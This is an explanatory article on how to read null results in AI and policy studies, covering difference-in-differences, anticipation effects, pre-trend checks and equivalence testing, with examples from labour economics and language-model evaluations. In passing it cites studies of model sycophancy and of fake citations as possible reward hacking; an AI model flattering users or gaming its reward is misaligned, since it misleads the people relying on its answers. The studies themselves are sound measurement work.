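# Telling an absent effect apart from an anticipated one in AI measurements

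## What a finding of no effect can mean

A null result is an estimated change that researchers cannot distinguish from zero. Null results are common in studies of artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a company trains a chatbot to be safer and the chatbot's test scores stay the same, or a new rule comes into force and the firms under it carry on as before. The training or the rule may have done nothing, or the effect may already have been in the "before" figure. The firms may have changed their conduct when they heard that the rule was coming, and the chatbot may have learned the safer behaviour at an earlier stage of training. Economists call the early reaction of people and firms anticipation, and they have argued for decades about how to handle it.

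*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is a clear example of a null result on AI in the labour market. It compares Danish workers who use AI chatbots with those who do not. The latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations with high exposure to chatbots, such as software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to official records of monthly pay and hours. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but that gap already existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. When only changes since that month were counted, the estimated effect on earnings and hours was zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2%.

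### Four readings of a null

*More than meets the ITT* (Kane, 2024) gives seven alternative explanations for a nonsignificant result in a survey experiment. Most findings of no effect in AI measurements can be read in one of four ways.

A finding of no effect may mean that there is none, but establishing this requires an estimate precise enough to exclude every effect large enough to matter. Statisticians check this with an equivalence test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of sycophancy (the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is asking), contains one comparison that passes this test and one that does not, both on the small model Qwen3-4B. With 196 free-form items, the effect was equivalent to zero within 4.5 percentage points, and the data were about twelve times as probable under no effect as under the alternative. A multiple-choice version had fewer items and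 a margin of 15.2 points, and its test could not rule out either a real effect or the absence of one.

A finding of no effect can also mean that the effect exists but the study was too weak to detect it, as that multiple-choice result illustrates. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, re-estimated two American comparisons between occupations with more and less exposure to AI. They calculated how far employment would fall if all the working time people report saving with AI turned into lower employment. For one of the comparisons, this would be a response of 0.36 on their scale, and the data rule out only responses above 0.39. So, under their assumptions about how AI use spreads across occupations, that null result is compatible with all the saved time having turned into lower employment.

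A null result can become significant with more data. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained models, which have been trained further to act as assistants. The simple comparison was not significant across twelve model versions, but it was when three more were added (p = 0.0039 or lower, depending on the analysis).

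Rare outcomes are much harder to detect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a safety test provides when none of its 520 prompts draws a harmful answer. This result is about fourteen times as probable for a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 200 as for one that misbehaves on one in 100. When the rates are one in 2,000 and one in 1,000, it is only about 1.3 times as probable for the safer model, so it provides almost no evidence about which model was tested.

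Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. In a field experiment in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, researchers gave a random group of small-business owners an assistant built on GPT-4. They found no statistically significant average effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The Danish null does not appear to come from effects canceling across occupations, since Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings in any of the eleven they studied, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

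The remaining possibility is absorption, meaning that the effect was already in the baseline. Humlum and Vestergaard raise a version of this in which firms change their demand for labour because they expect chatbots, whether or not they later adopt them. Adopters and non-adopters would then change their demand in the same way, and the estimate would shrink toward zero. Humlum and Vestergaard think such spillovers are small, partly because the eleven occupations held a steady 20% share of Denmark's total hours and earnings before and after chatbots arrived. That is evidence against a large early cut in exposed jobs across the economy, though a cut offset by growth could also leave the share steady.

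A larger sample can reveal an effect that was too small to detect, and splitting the sample can reveal effects that cancel each other out. Neither helps much with absorption, because the baseline already includes the anticipated effect.

### Baselines and comparison groups

Researchers call the act under study the treatment, whether it is a law, a product release or a stage of model training. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody observes the outcome without the treatment (the counterfactual), so researchers use something observable in its place, called the baseline. The baseline can be an earlier state of the same thing, a comparison group, an untreated model or a forecast.

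A textbook example is the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which only some states adopted. A before-and-after comparison of the expanding states alone would include the effects of anything else that was changing nationally, so researchers subtract the change in the states that did not expand. If insurance coverage rises by 8 percentage points in the expanding states and by 3 in the others, the difference-in-differences estimate is 5 percentage points.

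This is right only if both groups of states would have changed equally without the expansion, an assumption called parallel trends. No one can check it directly, because it concerns a counterfactual, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together earlier on. If their changes differed before the expansion, the difference is called a pre-trend, and most researchers take it as a warning. Kahn-Lang and Lang (2018) argue, however, that parallel movement beforehand is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trends to be parallel in the counterfactual.

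The Danish study also has a small pre-trend, since chatbot users were on a slightly better earnings path before ChatGPT came out. Humlum and Vestergaard adjust for this trend in the estimate that gives the 2% bound. Their month-by-month estimate doesn't adjust for it and rules out only changes above 3%. The adjustment makes sense here because few workers in 2021 can have been earning more because they expected a chatbot. When people do anticipate a treatment, the same adjustment could remove part of its effect.

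### The arithmetic of an absorbed effect

A short identity shows exactly how absorption produces a null. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, states it for two groups and two dates, date 0 just before the treatment officially starts and date 1 just after. It has four terms:

- ATT, the "average treatment effect on the treated", is the total effect at date 1: the treated group's average outcome minus what that average would have been had the treatment never been adopted or expected.
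- φ (phi) is the same difference at date 0, so it is the effect already present in the baseline period.
- δ (delta) is how much more the treated group would have changed between the two dates than the comparison group, without any treatment. Parallel trends means δ = 0.
- θ (theta) is the measured change, that is, the difference-in-differences estimate.

Suppose the treated group would have changed by U between the dates in any case. Over the same stretch the effect of the treatment grew from φ to ATT, which adds ATT − φ. The observed change in the treated group is therefore U + ATT − φ. The comparison group changed by C, and by definition U − C = δ. Subtracting one change from the other gives

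θ = (U + ATT − φ) − C = ATT − φ + δ

and, after rearranging,

**ATT = θ + φ − δ**

The derivation needs the comparison group to be free of the treatment and of any expectation of it.

Suppose the total effect is 10, trends are parallel, and 8 of the effect was already present at date 0. The measured change is 10 − 8 = 2, which is a null result in a study with a margin of error of 3. If the treated group had reacted fully before date 0, the measured change would have been exactly zero, whatever the sample size.

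The correction can be large in real data too. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) estimates how a minimum wage increase affected teenage employment in 2007. The estimated fall is 3.66% without anticipation. Allowing for one year of anticipation moves the baseline back and increases the estimated fall to 7.4%. If the earlier fall was a reaction to the coming increase, about half of the total came before the official date.

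Anticipation can also make the measured change larger than the total effect. This happens when the early reaction runs in the opposite direction, making φ negative. If φ = −8, the estimate is 18 when the total effect is 10, and 8 when the total effect is zero, so a treatment that doesn't change the later outcome appears to work. Medicare Part D, which brought prescription drug coverage to older Americans, is a likely case. Two years passed between the announcement and the start, and people could put off buying medicines until the coverage began, which would lower the baseline and inflate the measured increase. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, cite another example, in which landowners killed endangered animals on their land ahead of a law that would have barred development wherever those animals lived.

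### Why the same data fit different stories

Of the four terms, only θ can be estimated from the data. Fenaroli concludes that without restrictions on φ and δ, the measured change is consistent with any total effect, positive or negative. This is also true of a null result, because θ = 0 means only that the total effect equals φ − δ.

The period before the treatment does not settle the matter, because both anticipation and unequal trends would show up there. If there was no anticipation at some still earlier date, the pre-trend between that date and date 0 is δ₀ + φ, where δ₀ is the gap in underlying trends during that earlier stretch. The data give only this sum, not the separate values of δ₀ and φ. The table gives four invented cases with identical data, a pre-trend of 8 followed by a measured change of 0.

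| What happened | φ | δ₀ (before) | δ (after) | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treated group reacted early | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Trends were unequal, then became parallel | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Trends were unequal and stayed so | 0 | 8 | 8 | −8 |
| The treated group reacted early while otherwise falling behind | 12 | −4 | −4 | 16 |

Malani and Reif make the same point with the supply of doctors in American states, which rose before the states capped punitive damages. Doctors may have moved because they expected the caps. Or the states may have adopted caps for reasons connected with the supply of doctors, which is the usual explanation for such an early rise. Malani and Reif say they have no test that sharply separates the two.

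A flat pre-trend can be misleading, because anticipation and unequal underlying trends can cancel out. In Fenaroli's stylised model of a job-training programme, officials pick workers whose earnings are temporarily low and would have risen faster than other people's even without training. Once these workers learn that training is coming, they search less hard for work, which holds their earnings down. If the recovery adds 4 to earnings before the programme and reduced searching takes away 4, the pre-trend is zero. If training then raises earnings by 10 and the recovery adds another 2, the measured effect is 10 + 4 + 2 = 16, because reduced searching had lowered the baseline by 4. With other values, the same mechanism can hide an effect. If anticipation raises the outcome by 8 before the start, and the underlying trend gap is −8 before the start and −2 after it, a total effect of 10 yields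 a flat pre-trend and a measured change of 10 − 8 − 2 = 0.

In the lecture slides *Causal Inference using Difference-in-Differences*, Sant'Anna (2025) explains that researchers can test for anticipation if they assume parallel trends, and for parallel trends if they assume no anticipation. If both assumptions fail, "things can look good but be very bad".

Anticipation can also go unnoticed when the comparison group shares it. Malani and Reif imagine two states whose doctors are equally convinced that a cap is coming. Both groups adjust, so there is no pre-trend, but then only one state passes the cap. This case deserves attention in AI because news of a coming model or rule tends to reach everyone at once, and a group without expectations may be hard to find.

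Inferring a total effect from a null result therefore requires something from outside the estimate, such as an argument that nobody knew about the treatment, a limit on how large φ and δ could be (which gives a range of total effects), or, where the subject permits it, an experiment that removes the absorbed part.

### What "no anticipation" refers to

Most papers that use difference-in-differences list "no anticipation" as an assumption, usually defined to mean that treatment at a later date has no effect on the outcome at an earlier date. In *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025) point out that this is always true because causes come before their effects, so the assumption, read literally, rules out nothing.

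Researchers worry about the decision to treat, and people's knowledge of it, because both can come before the baseline measurement. Piccininni and colleagues therefore add the decision to the model as a separate event. In the Medicaid example, a state applies for permission to expand, researchers measure insurance coverage for the "before" figure, the expansion takes place, and researchers measure coverage again. The application can affect coverage before the first measurement. Some evidence of this comes from Pennsylvania, where insurers appear to have changed their premiums before the federal government approved the expansion. Properly stated, "no anticipation" means that the decision had no average effect on the baseline outcome among those who made it.

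With the decision in the model, they derive a causal form of the result above, in which the difference-in-differences estimate equals the effect of the treatment minus the effect of the decision on the baseline (θ = ATT − φ under parallel trends). This also requires that whoever decides on the policy always carries it out, and that the decision affects the later outcome only through the policy itself. The second condition fails if, for instance, the announcement sets off strikes that damage the economy for years.

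The separation also shows that "the effect of the policy" is ambiguous. In the earlier example, the total effect was 10, and 8 of it was absorbed before the policy started. If the government had cancelled the policy the night before, the early reaction might have stayed in place or unwound. If it would have stayed, carrying out the policy added 2, and the standard estimate is correct. If it would have unwound, with insurers putting their premiums back, carrying out the policy added the full 10, because the outcome would otherwise have returned to its starting level. The estimate is 2 in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what insurers would have done with premiums.

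### Expectation and earlier training

Firms and investors can react to news of a change before it happens, but a language model in training cannot. If its developer schedules a politeness fine-tune for March, that plan does not make the model more polite in January. A study of the fine-tune can still find no effect, because the model's January training text already contained many polite exchanges.

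*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) compares base and post-trained versions of two model families, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and MiMo-V2.5, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. The Qwen base model already edited source code and ran tests in a large share of its attempts, but was weaker at recovering from errors and finishing the task. The MiMo base model more often got stuck looking around. After post-training, both families edited, tested, recovered and submitted more reliably. Someone who scored only whether a model edits and tests code might well conclude that post-training does little for Qwen. However, the base and post-trained versions ran under different test procedures, so the comparison mixes the effects of training and procedure. The difference in procedure corresponds to δ, a gap that would exist even if training had changed nothing.

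The identity applies to a fine-tuned model as it does to a regulated firm, but φ has a different cause. Firms that react early to a rule do so because of it, so the 8 is part of the rule's effect. When a base model already behaves well, the 8 comes from earlier training and would be there without the fine-tune. It can count toward what training of this kind achieves over a model's whole development, but not toward what the final stage achieved.

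A null can therefore be a sound answer to what an act added on a particular date but a poor answer to what that kind of act does in total. In the running example, the act added 2 on the date studied, and a developer deciding whether to keep paying for a fine-tuning stage needs that number. The total effect is 10, which is the number a legislature needs when deciding whether to pass rules of this type. If the legislature relies on a study of the start date, it will conclude that such rules hardly matter. Someone who has seen the 10 may make the opposite mistake and credit all of it to the day the rule took effect, or to the last stage of training.

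## The view that earlier movement is part of the effect

A pre-trend may be the first part of the effect rather than a sign that the comparison is flawed. On this view, researchers should find out when people learned of the change and use a baseline from before that date. The question of which baseline to use goes back to evaluations of American job training in the 1970s.

### The dip in trainees' earnings

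In 1972 the economist Orley Ashenfelter joined the US Department of Labor to direct an office that evaluated government programmes. One programme, under the Manpower Development and Training Act, offered training meant to raise people's incomes. His office linked the programme's records to Social Security data to follow each trainee's earnings before and after the training. In *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor*, Ashenfelter (2014) recalls that trainees earned less than a random sample of workers in both periods, so he compared the change in the trainees' earnings with the change in the sample's. He describes this as the origin of difference-in-differences.

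The trainees' earnings, however, had fallen sharply just before they entered the programme, so the estimate depended on which period he used as the pre-treatment baseline. Economists call this fall Ashenfelter's dip, after the 1978 article in which he documented it. Suppose someone normally earns $100 a day, falls to $80 just before enrolling and returns to $100 afterwards. Training appears to have added $20 a day if the baseline is the last day before enrolment, and nothing if it is a few months earlier. Ashenfelter concluded that only random assignment could credibly solve the problem.

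One explanation for the dip is selection, in which people sign up for training because something has gone wrong and their earnings would have recovered anyway. *Labour by Design* (2022), a survey of the field, describes part of the later rise as a return to an earnings path that had been temporarily disrupted. The other explanation is anticipation. In Fenaroli's training model, people who expect to be trained search less for work. Fenaroli cites evidence from Crépon and colleagues that telling unemployed people about future training lowered the rate at which they left unemployment.

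Smith (1996), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, used the National JTPA Study, an experiment that randomly turned away some applicants for job training. Average earnings in the rejected group returned to their pre-dip level within six months. The dip was therefore temporary, but the recovery does not show what caused it. Applicants who had stopped looking for work because they expected a place would also have started looking again once rejected.

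Anticipation probably explains only a small part of the original dip, because evidence on who enrols favours selection. Heckman and Smith (1999), in *The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation*, found that moves between employment, unemployment and being out of the labour force drive participation more than earnings do, and that the recently unemployed were especially likely to join. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (2026), which checks statistical estimates against 37 randomised trials of training programmes, also traces the dip among adults to unexpected, temporary shocks such as losing a job.

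If the dip would have disappeared by the time of the later measurement, earnings before the dip are the better baseline under either explanation. The cause still matters for the total, because earnings that people give up while waiting for a programme are one of its costs. In Smith's data, the earnings of every rejected group except adult men later rose above their level before the dip, so even with the earlier baseline, a simple before-and-after comparison would count growth that happened without training as part of its effect.

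### Doctors and damage caps

Anticipation is easier to defend when the early movement goes in the same direction as the later effect and people had a reason to move early. Malani and Reif make this argument about the rise in the supply of doctors before American states capped punitive damages, the sums that courts award to punish a defendant.

They first argue that the supply of doctors did not cause the caps. Doctors' lobbies campaigned mainly for other reforms, and most of the caps on punitive damages covered every industry. Cases unrelated to medicine drove the adoptions, such as the $2.7 million award to a woman who spilled McDonald's coffee on herself. A state that feared losing doctors would have acted while their numbers were falling, as they were before caps on total damages, but the numbers were rising before punitive caps. If a business-friendly climate had both attracted doctors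 and led to the caps, the relative rise should have continued after adoption, and it did not.

Doctors also had reasons to anticipate changes in the law. In one Illinois county, neurosurgeons paid an average of $228,396 for malpractice insurance in 2004, while those in neighbouring Wisconsin paid less than a fifth of that. Moving a practice is expensive, so a new doctor choosing a state has to consider its future laws as well as its current ones.

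Malani and Reif used yearly counts of doctors by state and specialty from 1980 to 2001, with two years missing. They kept the specialties with the most malpractice risk and compared states that adopted caps with states that did not, from five years before adoption to four years after. Their preferred estimate leaves out states whose caps applied only to medicine and allows each state its own trend. When they ignore anticipation, they estimate that the caps raise the supply of doctors by 1.1%.

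Allowing for anticipation is difficult because nobody recorded what doctors expected. One approach adds a separate term for each of the four years before adoption. It uses the actual adoption date in place of expectations, which amounts to assuming that doctors foresaw the date perfectly. The other approach assumes that an expected cap matters less the further off it is, by a constant factor q for each year. Let yₜ be the (log) supply of doctors in year t, let dₜ be 1 if a cap is in force and 0 if not, and let E stand for what doctors expect in year t. Leaving out chance errors,

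yₜ = β(dₜ + q·E[dₜ₊₁] + q²·E[dₜ₊₂] + …)

The same equation holds for next year's supply. If doctors' forecasts are right on average, multiplying next year's equation by q and subtracting it removes every future term, apart from forecast errors:

yₜ = q·yₜ₊₁ + β·dₜ

Next year's supply now replaces all the unrecorded expectations. Once a permanent cap is in force, its effect is β(1 + q + q² + …), which equals β/(1 − q).

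An ordinary regression would still be biased, because next year's supply also reflects next year's chance events, which are part of the equation's error. The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that moves with next year's supply but not with the error. Economists normally use past values as instruments, but Malani and Reif propose future values, such as the supply of doctors two or three years ahead, which depends on the same expected caps. Future values fail if chance events persist for long, but Malani and Reif tested for this and found no sign of it.

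| Treatment of anticipation | Estimated effect of a cap in force |
|---|---|
| Ignored | 1.1% |
| Separate terms for four earlier years | 1.5% |
| Discounted expectations, no instrument | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Discounted expectations, past supply as instrument | 0.3% (not significant) |
| Discounted expectations, all future supply as instruments | 1.8% |
| Discounted expectations, supply two years ahead only | 2.2% |
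| Discounted expectations, supply three years ahead only | 2.6% |

The last row uses β = 0.007 and q = 0.735, which give 0.007 / (1 − 0.735), or about 0.026. The last two rows support the finding that anticipation at least doubles the estimate. They also imply that supply was already 0.9% to 1.9% higher in each of the two years before adoption.

The doubling is uncertain. Malani and Reif acknowledge that no two of their models differ significantly, and the effect nearly vanishes when they use past supply as the instrument. The size of the correction also depends on the specification. Without state trends, and with the same states left out, using a single future instrument raises the estimate only from 7.1% to between 7.7% and 7.9%. With all the states included and still no trends, the estimate rises from 4.5% to between 7.8% and 9.5%. The study shows how much the interpretation of a pre-trend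 can matter, but it gives only a rough idea of how many doctors moved early.

### Moving the reference period back

A simpler method needs no model of expectations. Sant'Anna sets it out under the name "limited anticipation", which means that people react to a treatment at most k periods before it starts, where k is known. If the treatment starts in period g, the method has three steps:

1. Choose k, the number of periods before the start in which people could have known.
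2. Move the reference period from g − 1, the last period before the start, to g − 1 − k, the last period before anyone could have reacted.
3. Estimate the difference-in-differences again from the new reference period.

With T for the treated group's average outcome and C for the comparison group's, the effect in period t is

**ATT(t) = [T(t) − T(g − 1 − k)] − [C(t) − C(g − 1 − k)]**

Setting k = 0 gives the ordinary estimate. A shift of this kind, with k equal to one year, roughly doubled the minimum wage estimate.

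In the invented example below, people first hear of a policy just after date −2, and the policy starts at date 1. Without the policy, the treated group's outcome would grow by 1 at each date, as the comparison group's does.

| Date | Treated | Comparison | Gap | k if this date is the reference | Estimated effect at date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| −2 | 51 | 41 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
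| −1 | 56 | 42 | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 61 | 43 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 62 | 44 | 18 | – | – |

With the usual reference at date 0, both groups grow by 1, so the estimated effect is 0. With date −2 as the reference, the treated group grows by 11 and the comparison group by 3, so the effect is 8. The formula also gives effects inside the window, 4 at date −1 and 8 at date 0. Malani and Reif would count these too, because they define the full effect as everything that accumulates before and after the start. The total over the three dates is then 4 + 8 + 8 = 20.

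### Choosing the window

The obvious objection is that the researcher chooses k, and can report an effect of 0, 4 or 8 by choosing it after seeing the table. Stopping where the estimate levels off, here at k = 2, doesn't solve this, because an unrelated gain between dates −2 and 0 would produce the same figures. A rising estimate isn't proof of anticipation either. When Malani and Reif added terms for one, two, three and then four earlier years to the version without state trends, the estimate climbed from 7.1% to 8.9%. They take the increase as a sign that each added year brings them closer to the true effect, but states that were steadily gaining doctors for some other reason would produce the same climb, because each step back adds another year of divergence.

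The best reply is to use evidence about what people knew to set k before looking at the outcomes. This is easiest when the change has a published announcement date, as many tax changes do. Newspapers can help when there is no such date. Pennsylvania adopted its cap in January 1997, and Malani and Reif found 84 articles mentioning "tort reform" in the state's two largest papers over the previous four years. The online archives began only in 1993, so the search could not go back further. The article they quote, from 1995, describes a cap on punitive damages as a key goal of the state's administration, but its headline names Whitman, then governor of neighbouring New Jersey. Pennsylvania is also one of the states that their preferred estimate leaves out. The articles make it plausible that doctors in the region could have heard about such reforms years ahead, but they don't establish the right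 k for the states in the estimate.

A longer window also strengthens the parallel trends assumption, which must now hold across the whole window as well as after the start. If the treated group would have gained 1 on the comparison group at each date without any policy, the ordinary estimate is too high by 1, and the estimate with k = 2 is too high by 3. Lengthening the window to capture more anticipation can therefore add more error than it removes.

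*Selection and parallel trends* (2022) gives an example in which such an error is large despite similar earlier trends. It uses data from the National Supported Work programme, an American training scheme. A difference-in-differences estimate with 1975 as the baseline put the gain in earnings at $3,621, while the experimental estimate was $1,794. The two groups' earnings changes between 1974 and 1975 differed by only $198, so moving the baseline back a year would barely alter the estimate and would push it slightly further from the experimental result. Adjusting for differences between the groups' characteristics helped much more, reducing the error to $642. A researcher who needs a long window is likely to gain more from a better comparison group than from another year of data.

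News can also leak out gradually, so no single date separates people who know from people who don't. Fenaroli cites a change to school funding in New York City that followed years of litigation. A window that opens at the final decision would miss anyone who had already acted on the likely outcome, and one that opens with the first lawsuit would include years in which few people expected anything. The discounting model doesn't need a cut-off, but it assumes that expectations fade at a constant rate and that forecasts are right on average. In the doctors' case, q = 0.735 implies that they discounted the future at 36% a year, which is at the upper end of published estimates.

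Malani and Reif suggest two ways to rely less on such assumptions. Researchers could survey people about what they expect, or at least survey a subsample and use it to estimate how expectations relate to variables in the data. They could also compare two treated groups that learn of the treatment at different times. If the group that learns first does not move first, the case for anticipation is weaker.

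## The view that a null stands until anticipation is shown

Sceptics let a null result stand until someone shows that anticipation took place, because anyone disappointed by a null can say that people had already reacted. If a new rule changes nothing on its start date, for example, they can say that firms complied early. Earlier data rarely rule this out, since a rise before the start date can be attributed to anticipation, and a flat outcome can be explained by saying that the comparison group may have expected the change too. An explanation that fits both patterns can be used to defend any failed hypothesis.

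Sceptics also have more ordinary explanations for early movement, which don't require a theory of what people knew and when. The policy may have been a response to the outcome, or to something connected with it, which is the "conventional diagnosis" that Malani and Reif argued against. An unrelated shock can also move the outcome early. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, point out that Democratic-leaning states were more likely to expand Medicaid and may also have faced different economic shocks.

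### What a credible null needs

A null should get this protection only if the data exclude effects large enough to matter, and many published nulls don't meet that condition. Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics*, collected 279 claims of no effect from the abstracts of articles in five leading economics journals. Over 72% said that a relationship was absent or negligible, without mentioning statistical significance, size or lack of evidence. He then reproduced the estimates behind 135 of the claims and tested whether the data excluded effects larger than a conventional benchmark for "small". Depending on the test, 37% to 63% of the estimates failed. Researchers he surveyed considered a failure rate of about 11% to 13% acceptable.

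When a study misses a real effect, the usual reason is low power. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and the customary minimum is 80%. A study reaches that minimum when the true effect is about 2.8 times the standard error. Fitzgerald cites an estimate that median power in economics is 18% or less, so studies in that field would often get an insignificant result even if the effect were real.

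An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there was no effect. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out effects of minus the margin or lower, and the other whether they rule out effects of plus the margin or higher. Both must succeed. In a large sample at the 5% level, the estimate must therefore lie between these two limits and more than 1.645 standard errors from each. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval must fit between them.

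Suppose that the margin is 5 and that two studies both estimate a change of 0.5:

| | Precise study | Noisy study |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1.5 | 4 |
| Ordinary test against zero | 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 | 0.5 / 4 = 0.13 |
| Distance from −5 | 5.5 / 1.5 = 3.67 | 5.5 / 4 = 1.38 |
| Distance from +5 | 4.5 / 1.5 = 3.00 | 4.5 / 4 = 1.13 |
| 90% interval | −2.0 to 3.0 | −6.1 to 7.1 |
| Power to detect an effect of 5 | 92% | 24% |
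| Verdict | Equivalent to zero | Inconclusive |

Neither study's result is significant in the ordinary test, and the noisy study's test statistic is closer to zero. But only the precise study passes the equivalence test.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, because the noisy study would also pass if they chose a margin of 7.5 afterwards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which concerns language models used as graders, reports the smallest margin that each result would have passed, and is careful to call these figures exclusion bounds rather than proof of equivalence. The bound for a replication on a Mistral model was 0.427 standard deviations, which the paper treats as inconclusive.

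Such care is rare in at least one area of AI. Developers often compress a language model, storing its numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run, and then announce that it performs as well as the original. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims and found none that stated a numerical margin in advance. He says that readers cannot check the claims, but he doesn't call any of them false.

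Singh also works out how many test questions such a claim needs. Let p be the share of questions on which exactly one of the two models is right, and m the margin. For 80% power, assuming that the models are truly equal,

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √p / m]²

In his own experiment, two compressed versions of the model Qwen2.5-7B scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other on 1,000 maths problems. They disagreed on 17.66% of the problems, with about half of the disagreements favouring each version. With a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,730 problems, nearly three times as many as he used. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

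### A small change is not a small total

The precise study shows that the measured change is small, but not whether the total effect is, because the total also depends on φ, the part already in the baseline, and δ, the gap in underlying trends. If trends were parallel and 8 of the effect was already in the baseline, an interval of −2 to 3 for the measured change would become 6 to 11 for the total. The whole interval stays within the margin of 5 only if φ − δ is between −3 and 2, and the equivalence test provides no evidence on that. The sceptic therefore needs a separate reason to think that little of the effect occurred early.

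Most researchers offer a flat pre-trend as their reason. In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth studied how well this check works in practice. He searched three American economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with an event-study plot, a graph of the gap between the groups at each date before and after the treatment. Twelve of them had usable data, reported standard errors and met his other criteria. For each of the twelve, he simulated data with the paper's number of periods and level of noise, and added a trend that pulled the groups apart at a constant rate. A simulated study passed if no single gap before the treatment was statistically significant, the criterion researchers use most often.

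Roth set the trend steep enough for the check to detect it half the time. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the effect the original paper reported, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. With a steeper trend that the check detected 80% of the time, the interval excluded the true effect more than half the time in ten of the twelve papers.

This is largely because a steady trend opens the same gap before the treatment as after it. Suppose there is one period before and one after, both equally noisy, and the treatment does nothing. If the check misses the trend half the time, the study will also report a false effect half the time, ten times the intended 5% rate.

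Keeping only the studies that pass can increase bias, as it did in simulations for most of the twelve papers. The increase was up to 103% of the original bias for the first period after treatment, and up to 48% for the average over all later periods. This happens because both comparisons share a reference date, so the noise that hides a trend before that date also distorts the change after it.

The same mechanism can also produce a null. Suppose the treated group loses 3 per period relative to the comparison group, and a treatment adds 6 at date 1. The true gaps at dates −1, 0 and 1 are 0, −3 and 0, so the change from date 0 to date 1 is 3. If chance adds 3 to the gap at date 0, the measured gaps are 0, 0 and 0. The study passes and finds no change, although the treatment added 6.

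Roth's simulations cover only straight-line trends and published papers, which journals may have selected for insignificant pre-trends. A trend that steepens over time is harder to detect, and one that levels off is easier. The simulations also assume that the treatment has no effect before it starts. But the low power also applies to anticipation, because a pre-trend test responds to the size and pattern of the early gaps whatever caused them. Power rises only gradually with sample size. In simulations with 1,000 units, *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) puts the detection rate at 63% for groups that drift apart by 0.05 standard deviations a period.

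One remedy is to test the pre-trend for equivalence, so that a study passes only if the data show that the early gap is small. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applies such tests to data from a 2004 study and concludes that the study's reported effects may be trend differences that ordinary checks missed. Roth and colleagues consider these tests an improvement but warn that passing one does not make the later confidence interval valid.

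Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*, derive intervals that stay valid after their own check. This requires the extra assumption that if the early gap is below a level set in advance, the later departure from parallel trends is no worse than the early one. They applied the method to a Vietnamese reform that abolished district councils in some provinces. Two of three outcomes passed the check, with intervals that included zero. The third, whether an area had an agricultural extension centre, failed so badly that they reported no estimate for it. The method still assumes that nobody anticipated the treatment, so it makes a null more credible for the change after the treatment starts, but not for the total effect.

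### What anticipation predicts

Sceptics can make their demand specific by listing patterns that should appear if people reacted early but not if the treatment does nothing.

If anticipation explains why a real effect shows up as a null, the outcome must have moved early, after the news and in the same direction as the effect. If trends are parallel, the early movement must also be about as large as the effect said to have been absorbed. Early movement in the opposite direction cannot explain such a null. Alpert found movement of this kind in *The anticipatory effects of Medicare Part D on drug utilization*, where people cut back on drugs for chronic conditions before the coverage began.

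Researchers also need to commit beforehand to the direction they expect an anticipation effect to take. Alpert's dissertation, *Essays on the Consequences of Publicly Provided Prescription Drug Insurance*, explains that in theory anticipation could lower or raise spending, because people may wait for the lower price or may spend more at once because they expect to be better off.

An unrelated shock that follows the news would look the same as anticipation. Malani and Reif checked two candidates, income per head and public medical payments, and found that neither moved with the adoption of punitive damage caps. This is evidence against those two explanations, but little evidence against others. Diffuse news is also hard to date. Their 84 Pennsylvania newspaper articles are spread over four years, so almost any movement in that period would count as coming after the news.

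Early movement should also be larger where people expected the change more strongly. Malani and Reif note that some liability reforms apply retroactively, which gives doctors more reason to care about future law. If doctors knew which reforms would be retroactive, the early rise should be steeper in the states adopting them. But expectations aren't random. People may expect a rule most where the problem is already changing fastest, or expect it because they see others changing. Either would produce the same correlation even if no one acted in anticipation.

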